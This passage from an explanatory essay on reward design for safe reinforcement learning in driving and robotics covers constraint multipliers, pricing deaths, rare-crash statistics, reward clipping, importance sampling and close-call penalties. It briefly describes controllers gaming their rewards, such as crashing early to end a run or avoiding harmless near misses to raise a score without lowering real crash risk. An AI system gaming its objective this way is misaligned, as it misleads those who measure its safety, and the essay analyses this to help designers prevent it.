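The return here leaves out the crash penalty. A common way to solve the problem is to put the penalty back in as a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which the algorithm adjusts during training:

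maximise expected return − λ × (expected failures − d)

After each round of training, the algorithm measures the failure rate and updates the multiplier:

new λ = the larger of 0 and [λ + step size × (failure rate − d)]

The penalty rises when the controller fails more often than the limit allows and falls when it fails less often, stopping at zero if the limit makes no difference.

For example, in Isele's left turn, the fast policy crashes on one crossing in 100 and the patient policy on one in 1,000, and the patient policy scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 21.3. Suppose the limit is one crash in 200 crossings, the multiplier starts at 10 and the step size is 200. The controller starts with the fast policy, whose crash rate exceeds the limit by 0.005, so the multiplier rises by 1 each round. After 12 rounds it reaches 22, and the controller switches to the patient policy. The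 crash rate is now 0.004 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.8 to 21.2, and the controller switches back.

The multiplier fluctuates around 21.3 because neither policy matches the limit exactly. The best solution randomly uses the fast policy on 44% of crossings and the patient one on the rest, which gives exactly one crash in 200. But at a multiplier of 21.3, the two policies and every mixture of them score the same. An algorithm that finds the correct multiplier may therefore return the fast policy, which crashes twice as often as the limit allows.

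Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a controller that can either stay where it is for no reward or fail for a reward of 1. The limit on risk is 0.01, and at the correct multiplier of 10, a controller that always fails scores as well as one that meets the limit. They conclude that a fixed penalty alone is a poor way to meet a limit above zero.

Their example also shows how discounting can make a limit misleading. Each failure comes one step after the decision that causes it, and the discount factor is 0.1, so each failure counts as 0.1 failures. A limit of 0.01 on discounted failures therefore allows the controller to fail on 10% of runs. A designer who wants to limit the actual crash rate has to count failures without discounting, and should check the finished policy's crash rate instead of relying on the multiplier.

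*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) offers a firmer guarantee that the controller will stay within a safety limit, even during training. The method requires advance knowledge of how actions affect safety, which may be realistic for a machine in a factory but not for a car in traffic.

A designer can also set several limits, each with its own multiplier. A car could have separate limits for deaths, injuries and damage. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) warns that limits can conflict, and lists two simple limits for driving, avoiding collisions and keeping a buffer. A car that swerves around a child may have to pass too close to a parked van, so the designer still has to decide which limit matters more.

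### Limits can be as arbitrary as penalties

The 2024 *ROSARL* poster criticizes researchers' frequent use of a large limit, such as 25. If each unsafe event counts as 1, this limit allows an average of 25 unsafe events. A round-number limit needs as much justification as a crash penalty of 10 or 100.

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) argues that limits need careful tuning and that a badly chosen one can lead to a poor policy. Its alternative uses the penalty formula from Thomas and colleagues and also reduces the controller's ordinary rewards when a failure seems likely. In seven simulated robot tasks, this method had considerably fewer failures than six other methods, with similar or higher returns.

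The designer still has to choose a setting called *aggressiveness*, which determines how far the controller puts performance ahead of safety. A regulator or passenger can discuss a failure limit because its meaning is plain, but a value for aggressiveness means little outside the algorithm.

### The multiplier as a price

The multiplier that matches a limit is the limit's *shadow price*. It measures how much the return would rise if the designer allowed one more failure. In the left-turn example, allowing one more crash per 1,000 crossings would raise the average return by 0.0213 a crossing, or 21.3 per extra crash. At the value of time used earlier, a safety limit of one crash in 200 crossings therefore also implies a price of less than $3 per crash, which is indefensibly low.

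The conversion works in both directions, as a taxi example with invented safety figures shows. Suppose a taxi on a 10 km trip has the same fatality rate as human drivers, one death per 128 million km, and each extra minute the trip takes halves the risk. Each minute costs the taxi's one passenger 36 cents.

| Extra time per trip | Distance per death | Cost per death prevented by the last minute added |
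|---|---|---|
| None | 128 million km | |
| 1 minute | 256 million km | $9.3 million |
| 2 minutes | 512 million km | $18.6 million |
| 3 minutes | 1,024 million km | $37.2 million |

The first minute costs 36 cents and lowers the chance of a death by about 39 in a billion, which works out to $9.3 million per death prevented. The second minute costs the same but removes half as much risk, so its cost per death prevented is twice as high.

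With a penalty of $13.7 million per death, the taxi adds the first minute but not the second, which results in one death per 256 million km. If a regulator instead requires at least 512 million km per death, the taxi must add the second minute, so the limit implies a penalty of at least $18.6 million. A limit of 400 million km implies the same minimum penalty, because the taxi must add the second minute on some of its trips.

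Uncertainty about the VSL leads to a wide range of death rates here. At $8 million, the taxi adds no time, and at $20 million it adds two minutes and kills a quarter as many people. The designer can also use the table to check a proposed limit. One that implies a price of $1 billion per death is probably too strict, and one that implies $50,000 is far too loose.

This comparison requires the multiplier to be expressed in money, which is possible only if at least one ordinary reward has a reliable price. Passengers' time is usually the best choice, because almost every driving reward includes it in some form.

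### Who can justify a limit or a price

A limit is easier to justify when there is an existing record to compare it with. For driverless cars, that record is the death rate with human drivers, and a regulator can require a lower rate without putting a monetary value on a death. For ACAS X, it was the performance of TCAS, the older system. A technology that replaces nothing has no such record, so a limit for it would need another justification.

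A price is easier to justify for common, minor losses. An operator knows what repairs and delays cost, and few people object to trading a scratched bumper against passengers' time. It is harder for a company to justify deciding how many strangers its cars may kill, whether it expresses the decision as a price or a limit. Using a limit wouldn't hide the price from a jury, because the training records would contain the multiplier, which acts as the price.

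Prices and limits also respond differently when the value of time changes. Suppose the taxi carries four passengers, so that a minute is worth $1.45. Preventing a death by adding the first minute now costs $37.2 million, so with a fixed price of $13.7 million per death, the taxi adds no time and puts pedestrians at twice the risk they faced when it carried one passenger. A limit of one death per 256 million km protects them equally in both cases.

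Now suppose the taxi is empty, nobody is waiting for it, and an extra minute costs only 8 cents. At $13.7 million a death, adding three minutes is worthwhile and reduces the death rate to about one per billion km. Under the limit alone, the taxi would add only one minute, because that is enough to meet the limit and the limit doesn't reward any further safety.

A designer can get the advantages of both by training with a price and a limit together:

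penalty per death = VSL + λ

The multiplier rises to about $23.5 million for the taxi with four passengers, bringing the total penalty to the $37.2 million needed to meet the limit. It stays at zero for the empty taxi because the VSL alone makes the car safer than the limit requires. A public authority should set the limit, since it protects people who never agreed to the risk, while the operator can supply the prices of time, fuel and repairs. Either way, the death rate to be estimated is less than one per 100 million km, so a simulator may run for a very long time without producing a single death.

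## Learning from a large penalty that is almost never observed

A crash penalty of the right size can still produce a bad controller, because the controller learns from the penalty only when it crashes, which almost never happens on real roads or in any simulation that matches them.

### One crash in a million trips

Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million and the penalty is 1 million. The expected loss is 1 per trip, but no single trip loses 1. Nearly all of them lose nothing, and one in a million loses the full amount. With a crash probability of *p*, the standard deviation of the loss is

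penalty × √(p × (1 − p)) ≈ 1,000

The standard error, or typical error of an average over *n* trips, is the single-trip standard deviation of 1,000 divided by √n. Reducing it to 0.1, which is 10% of the true mean, takes (1,000 / 0.1)² = 100 million trips.

| Trips | Expected crashes | Chance of seeing no crash | Standard error, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1,000% |
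| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

The relative error of the estimated mean penalty depends only on the number of crashes observed, and getting it down to 10% takes about 100 of them. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because doubling it doubles both the mean and the standard error.

If the training software updates the policy after every 10,000 trips, 99 updates in 100 contain no crash, and the penalty has no effect on them, however large it is. In an update that does contain a crash, the average loss is 100 per trip, a hundred times the true average.

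Training also has to compare policies, which is harder than measuring one. If a slightly slower driving style crashes 10% less often, its expected loss is 0.9 instead of 1. Each style needs about 190 million trips before that difference is even as large as its standard error.

### The miles needed to measure a death rate

The same arithmetic applies to testing a finished car. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

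| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| With no failures, to show a rate no higher than human drivers' | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| To estimate a rate like human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

All the figures use 95% confidence, and the last row also allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. The 8.8 billion miles correspond to 96 deaths, close to the 100 crashes in the example above. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 400 years to cover that distance.

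A large improvement takes fewer miles to prove. By the same formula, a car with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles. But only about six deaths would occur over that distance, and the formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than 30 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this criticism of several published estimates and proposes a different method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

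Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered nearly the 275 million miles in the first row. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, including 50 million since the end of March. Federal records for the year to May 2026 include one death, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. Allowing for one death raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

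Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles, though its fleet is growing. Injuries are already common enough to measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles. Its president, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

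### Estimates that jump and cars that stop

Most training methods keep a *value function*, which estimates the return the controller can expect from each situation. A rare, enormous penalty makes this estimate unstable.

The simplest version is a single running estimate of the crash loss per trip, which moves a thousandth of the way towards each new result. The estimate is zero until the first crash. A crash with a penalty of 1 million pushes it to −1,000, and each safe trip then shrinks it by 0.1%. It reaches the correct value of −1 after about 6,900 safe trips, then keeps shrinking towards zero. Over a very long run the estimate averages −1, but at any given moment it is almost certain to be badly wrong.

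Now suppose a safe trip earns 5. Just before the crash, the controller underestimates the danger and drives. Afterward, it estimates that driving loses 995 a trip, so it parks and makes no further trips that could correct the estimate. A milder form of the same effect may explain why the truck crawled along the highway.

A neural network adds a further difficulty because it applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. One crash beside a parked van lowers the estimated values of many safe trips past parked vans. Cai and Hsu describe the opposite problem in LeTS-Drive, where the correct values are hard for a network to fit because they change drastically within a short distance of a collision.

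Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that the car will keep moving. *Imitation learning* trains a network to copy recorded human driving, without any reward or penalty. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) reports that such models can learn to stop well but fail to set off again, because the recordings contain few moments when a driver pulls away from rest.

### Crashing to end the run

A controller can gain by crashing early when every remaining step would bring a penalty, as with the car stuck behind an obstacle. In the documentation for highway-env, a widely used set of simple driving simulations, Farama Foundation's *Rewards* forbids negative rewards because they may encourage a car to cause a collision when it can't find a satisfactory way to continue. The usual reward in highway-env combines speed with a collision term and is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

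The same page justifies the rescaling by saying that multiplying all rewards or adding a constant to them leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true of multiplying by a positive number, but adding a constant is harmless only if every run has the same length. If all runs here had the same length, there would be no need to ban negative rewards.

Suppose a car is stuck with 200 steps left, the penalty is 0.1 for each step of waiting and 10 for a crash, and a crash ends the run.

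| | Wait | Crash now |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −20 | −10 |
| 0.1 added to every step | 0 | −9.9 |
| 1 added to every step | 180 | −9 |

The added constant acts as an extra crash penalty that shrinks as less of the run remains, so it strongly deters early crashes but barely deters late ones. If arriving also ends the run, the constant can reward a car for delaying its arrival.

The same trap probably explains the 100% collision rate in the robot arm's preliminary runs, where hitting a pillar ended the attempt. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* doesn't explain the rate, but its reward function suggests this cause. At each step, the arm loses 0.05 plus its distance from the goal in metres, so an arm that hovered 20 cm away for all 100 steps would lose 25. Unless the penalty for hitting a pillar was larger than that, an arm that hadn't yet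 learned to reach the goal would lose less by hitting one immediately.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (*Balancing Progress and Safety*, 2025) remove one source of the problem by ending a run without penalty when it exceeds its time limit. A car that needs to wait for a gap at an intersection then receives no extra penalty if time runs out.

A penalty based on real losses mostly removes the incentive to crash rather than wait. If a passenger's time is valued at $21.80 an hour, even a $2,000 scrape costs as much as 3.8 days of one passenger's waiting, so no traffic jam would make crashing worthwhile. This holds only if the penalty is not reduced during training.

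### Clipping and normalisation

Neural networks learn more smoothly from numbers of similar size, so training software often changes the rewards before the controller receives them. *Clipping* replaces any reward outside a set range with the nearest limit. *Normalisation* rescales rewards, either all together or term by term.

The table uses the earlier 10 km taxi trip, which takes 15 minutes and costs $8.90 in time, fuel and running costs.

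| | Original, in dollars | Everything divided by 13.7 million | Clipped to between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 14 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| One second of travel time | −0.0061 | −0.00000000044 | −0.0061 |
| One death | −13,700,000 | −1 | −1 |
| Delay as bad as one death | 72 years | 72 years | 165 seconds |

Dividing every reward by the same number preserves the relative sizes the designer chose, but the small rewards may be lost to rounding. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks keep about seven significant digits, so adding the scaled penalty for one second of delay to a value near −1 doesn't change it.

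Clipping discards the economic values behind the rewards, including the estimated value of a statistical life. A safe trip now returns 1 − 8.90 = −7.90, while a fatal crash right after setting off returns about −1. Parking scores best. Once the car is moving, a fatal crash scores better than finishing the trip if more than about three and a half minutes of driving remain.

Clipping rewards after dividing them by a constant distorts them less than clipping alone, but it still limits how large a loss can count. If the designer divides by 100,000 and then clips at −1, every loss is capped at $100,000, so a moderate injury, valued at $640,000 on the federal scale, counts the same as a death.

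Some software divides rewards by the standard deviation of the returns so far. While the car has had no fatal crash, the returns vary by a few dollars. After one death in a million trips, the standard deviation jumps to about $13,700, and the scaled reward for arriving shrinks by a factor of thousands. The rewards stay in proportion to each other, but the values the network has learned are now on the wrong scale.

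Normalising each term separately moves the price into the weights. Abouelazm and colleagues scale every objective to between 0 and 1 so that designers can see how much each contributes. Their collision penalty is

−weight × (0.5 + 0.5 × speed / maximum speed)

The hardest collision is therefore penalized only twice as much as the gentlest, and no more than leaving the road. By the injury curve discussed earlier, a pedestrian hit at 80 km/h is 39 times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. The weight could represent an economic loss, but the researchers tuned it empirically.

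A designer who wants to keep a loss-based penalty should divide all rewards by the same fixed number, turn off reward clipping, and check the rewards that reach the learning algorithm instead of those in the reward function.

### Showing the controller more crashes

If crashes are too rare to learn from, the designer can make them more common in training. Many algorithms allow this through *experience replay*, which *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* describes as storing past steps in a buffer and sampling from it during training. Normally every step is equally likely to be sampled, but the designer can have the software sample crashes more often.

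Replaying rare failures more often, if done carelessly, makes them seem more likely than they are. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 drives past a parked van, and a child ran out in one of them. If the software replays that drive 100 times and the others once each, the controller learns that a child appears 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. This has much the same effect as making the penalty almost 100 times too large.

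*Importance sampling* corrects the odds by giving each sample the weight

weight = true probability / probability in training

In the example, each copy of the accident gets a weight of 1/100. The true reward and the best policy are then unchanged.

In a simulator, the gain can be large. Suppose the designer makes every kind of crash 10,000 times as common, so that the car in the opening example crashes on one trip in 100. The penalty for each crash is then divided by 10,000, from 1 million to 100. The expected loss is still 1, but the standard deviation falls from 1,000 to about 10, and the number of trips needed falls from 100 million to about 10,000.

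The estimate is accurate only if it covers every kind of crash. If the designer forgets one that causes a tenth of the losses, the estimate settles at 90% of the true value and looks just as precise. Replaying a recorded crash adds no information about other crashes, so an estimate from ten logged crashes still has a relative error of about 32%, however often the software replays them.

Outside driving, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to the random choices an AI model makes. The researchers altered the model's weights to make rare outcomes more common, then corrected for the change. For events with a probability below one in 10 million, in the settings where they could best check the answer, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. It estimates how often a failure happens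 but doesn't train the model to avoid it. To use it for driving, a designer would also have to model other people's behaviour, which causes much of the danger.

*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) scores moments in recorded driving by how rare the driver's combination of acceleration and turning is across millions of recorded steps. Rare actions such as emergency braking get high scores, and training can then emphasise those moments. Selecting steps by the situation and the action, before knowing the result, doesn't distort the odds of what follows. The paper's other version scores a whole scenario by its most unusual moments. This also shows the controller the build-up to an emergency, but it makes ordinary-looking build-ups seem more dangerous than they are unless the designer corrects for the selection.

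*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) stages rare hazards in simulation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. A car exploring by itself often hits the pedestrian at once and learns little about what it should have done. An expert controller therefore takes over when the risk rises, and the learner trains on what the expert did. Compared with SAC, a standard algorithm, the method reduced the collision rate by 76.8% in the hostile scenarios used for training and by 69.9% in others held back for testing. These figures show that the car handles hazards better once they arise, but they don't measure the crash rate on ordinary roads, where such hazards are far less frequent.

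### Learning crash risk separately

Another remedy leaves the rewards alone and splits the estimate in two. Cai and Hsu divide the value function of LeTS-Drive into a part for speed and smoothness and a part for collisions:

total value = driving value + collision value

The network learns the two parts of the value separately. For each part, it first predicts whether the value is zero, as it often is for collisions, and if not, how large it is. The planner still chooses the action with the highest total. Because rewards are additive, the two parts always sum to the original value, so this method doesn't change the best policy.

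Actions have to be chosen using the driving and collision estimates together, and both estimates have to be based on those same actions. If the driving estimate were based on always going as fast as possible and the collision estimate on always waiting, their sum wouldn't match anything a car could do. For the same reason, a designer can't change the crash penalty afterwards and add the old estimates together, because a new penalty changes how the car drives, which changes both estimates.

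Splitting the estimate keeps a large collision penalty from obscuring small differences in driving time, but it doesn't produce more crashes to learn from. LeTS-Drive addresses this with a planner that simulates many possible futures at each step. On new crowds at the intersection where it trained, the version that learned directly from the planner had near misses in 0.57% of steps, compared with 1.00% for planning without learning. It also drove 22% slower. Cai and Hsu did not test the system without the split, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it.

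### Raising the penalty in stages

Knox's team proposed starting with a small crash penalty and raising it as the driving improves. In the 10 km example, where a safe trip returns 1 and parking returns 0, driving is worthwhile as long as

penalty < (1 − crash rate) / crash rate

| Crash rate | Highest penalty at which driving still pays | Trips needed to measure the crash rate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
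| 1 in 10 | 9 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 10 million |

A beginner car that crashes on one trip in ten would stay parked if the crash penalty were 80,000, but with a penalty of 8 it can earn more reward by driving, and still more by crashing less often. The designer raises the penalty at each stage, keeping it just below the level at which the car would stop driving.

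Knox and colleagues count the reduced penalty as temporary shaping reward. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the same as if it had started there. But if the designer stops raising it early because the car is driving well, it becomes an ordinary tuned penalty. The controller may also keep habits it learned when the penalty was smaller, so it needs plenty of training at the final value.

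A staged penalty can get a car out of its parking space, but as the last column of the table shows, crashes are so rare by the later stages that the controller again receives almost no information about them. The staged penalty would have to be combined with importance sampling or a similar method.

The truck's curriculum applied the full accident penalties from the first stage, so it did not test this proposal. Cai and Hsu offer some evidence that raising the penalty gradually isn't always necessary. Two versions of LeTS-Drive that planned with the full collision penalty throughout first reduced near misses by slowing down, then gradually sped up while keeping near misses low. They had a planner to show them how to drive safely at speed, which is similar to having the good starting policy that Knox's team also recommends.

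### Penalizing close calls

On the road, as in the air, near misses happen far more often than crashes. If one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash, the car in the opening example has a near miss on one trip in 1,000. Observing 100 near misses would then take only about 100,000 trips. A penalty of 1,000 per near miss would have the same expected value as a penalty of 1 million per crash.

This works only while the 1-in-1,000 figure holds, and checking it requires crash data. Training also changes the figure. A controller could learn to avoid the harmless near misses, such as passing close to a parked car at walking pace, but keep having the dangerous ones, which would improve its score without lowering its crash rate.

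Abouelazm and colleagues use a continuous version. Their penalty depends on the gap between the car and another vehicle or an obstacle. In one direction, it has the form

risk penalty = 1 / (1 + (gap / desired gap)^a)^b

It equals 1 when the two touch and falls almost to zero beyond the desired gap, at a rate that *a* and *b* control. One version of the desired gap is fixed, and another grows with the speeds and accelerations involved, based on a published set of rules for keeping a safe distance in the worst case. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, cars trained with this reward had 21% fewer collisions on average than cars trained with other rewards, and they got further along their routes. The penalty changes the best policy, because a car loses reward for a small gap even when no collision follows.

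The robot-arm study shows why feedback before a collision can achieve what a larger penalty can't. The arm couldn't see the pillars and had to use the rewards to learn where they were. After training, the researcher increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 55 mm.

| Training reward | Closest approach to a pillar | Reached the goal without a collision, original pillars | Same, widest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
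| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus a penalty for being close | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The arm incurs no collision penalty whether it misses the pillar by 1 mm or 10 cm, so the shortest safe path runs along the pillar. Making the penalty 50 times as large hardly changes that path. A penalty for closeness kept the arm well clear of the pillar and ended collisions during training at least eight times sooner, but it made the path about 19% longer.

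A penalty for being close can also go wrong when it replaces the crash penalty entirely. Cai and Hsu found the original collision penalty too large and too rare for one of their training methods, so they substituted

reward = 0.05 × speed / maximum speed − 0.025 × lane change − 1 / (9t²)

where *t* is the number of seconds to a collision if nobody changes course. A step with a third of a second left subtracts 1, as much as 20 steps at full speed add. Under the original reward, a collision at top speed outweighed 9,125 steps of standing still. One controller that learned from its own driving with the new reward became very cautious. Another that learned from the planner's driving became too aggressive. Cai and Hsu attribute the difference mainly to what each had experienced.

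It is possible to reward caution in advance without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell, whose result the robot-arm study cites, proved that this works if the extra reward for moving from one state to the next has the form

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is any score for how promising a state is, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is −5 next to a pillar and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The arm loses 5 points of reward as it approaches the pillar and gets them back as it leaves. This gives it an early warning without changing the total reward for a close pass. If the run can end in a crash, Φ has to be 0 afterwards, or the crash penalty will change by 5.

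This form would therefore not have produced the arm's wide margin. The true reward provided little reason for such a wide margin, because the pillars drifted by no more than 15 mm and kept the same width throughout training. A designer who expects pillars of different widths can vary them in the simulator. Skimming the surface then causes collisions in training, so the ordinary collision penalty encourages the arm to keep its distance. The study mentions this option but did not use it, because its aim was to test the arm on widths absent from training.
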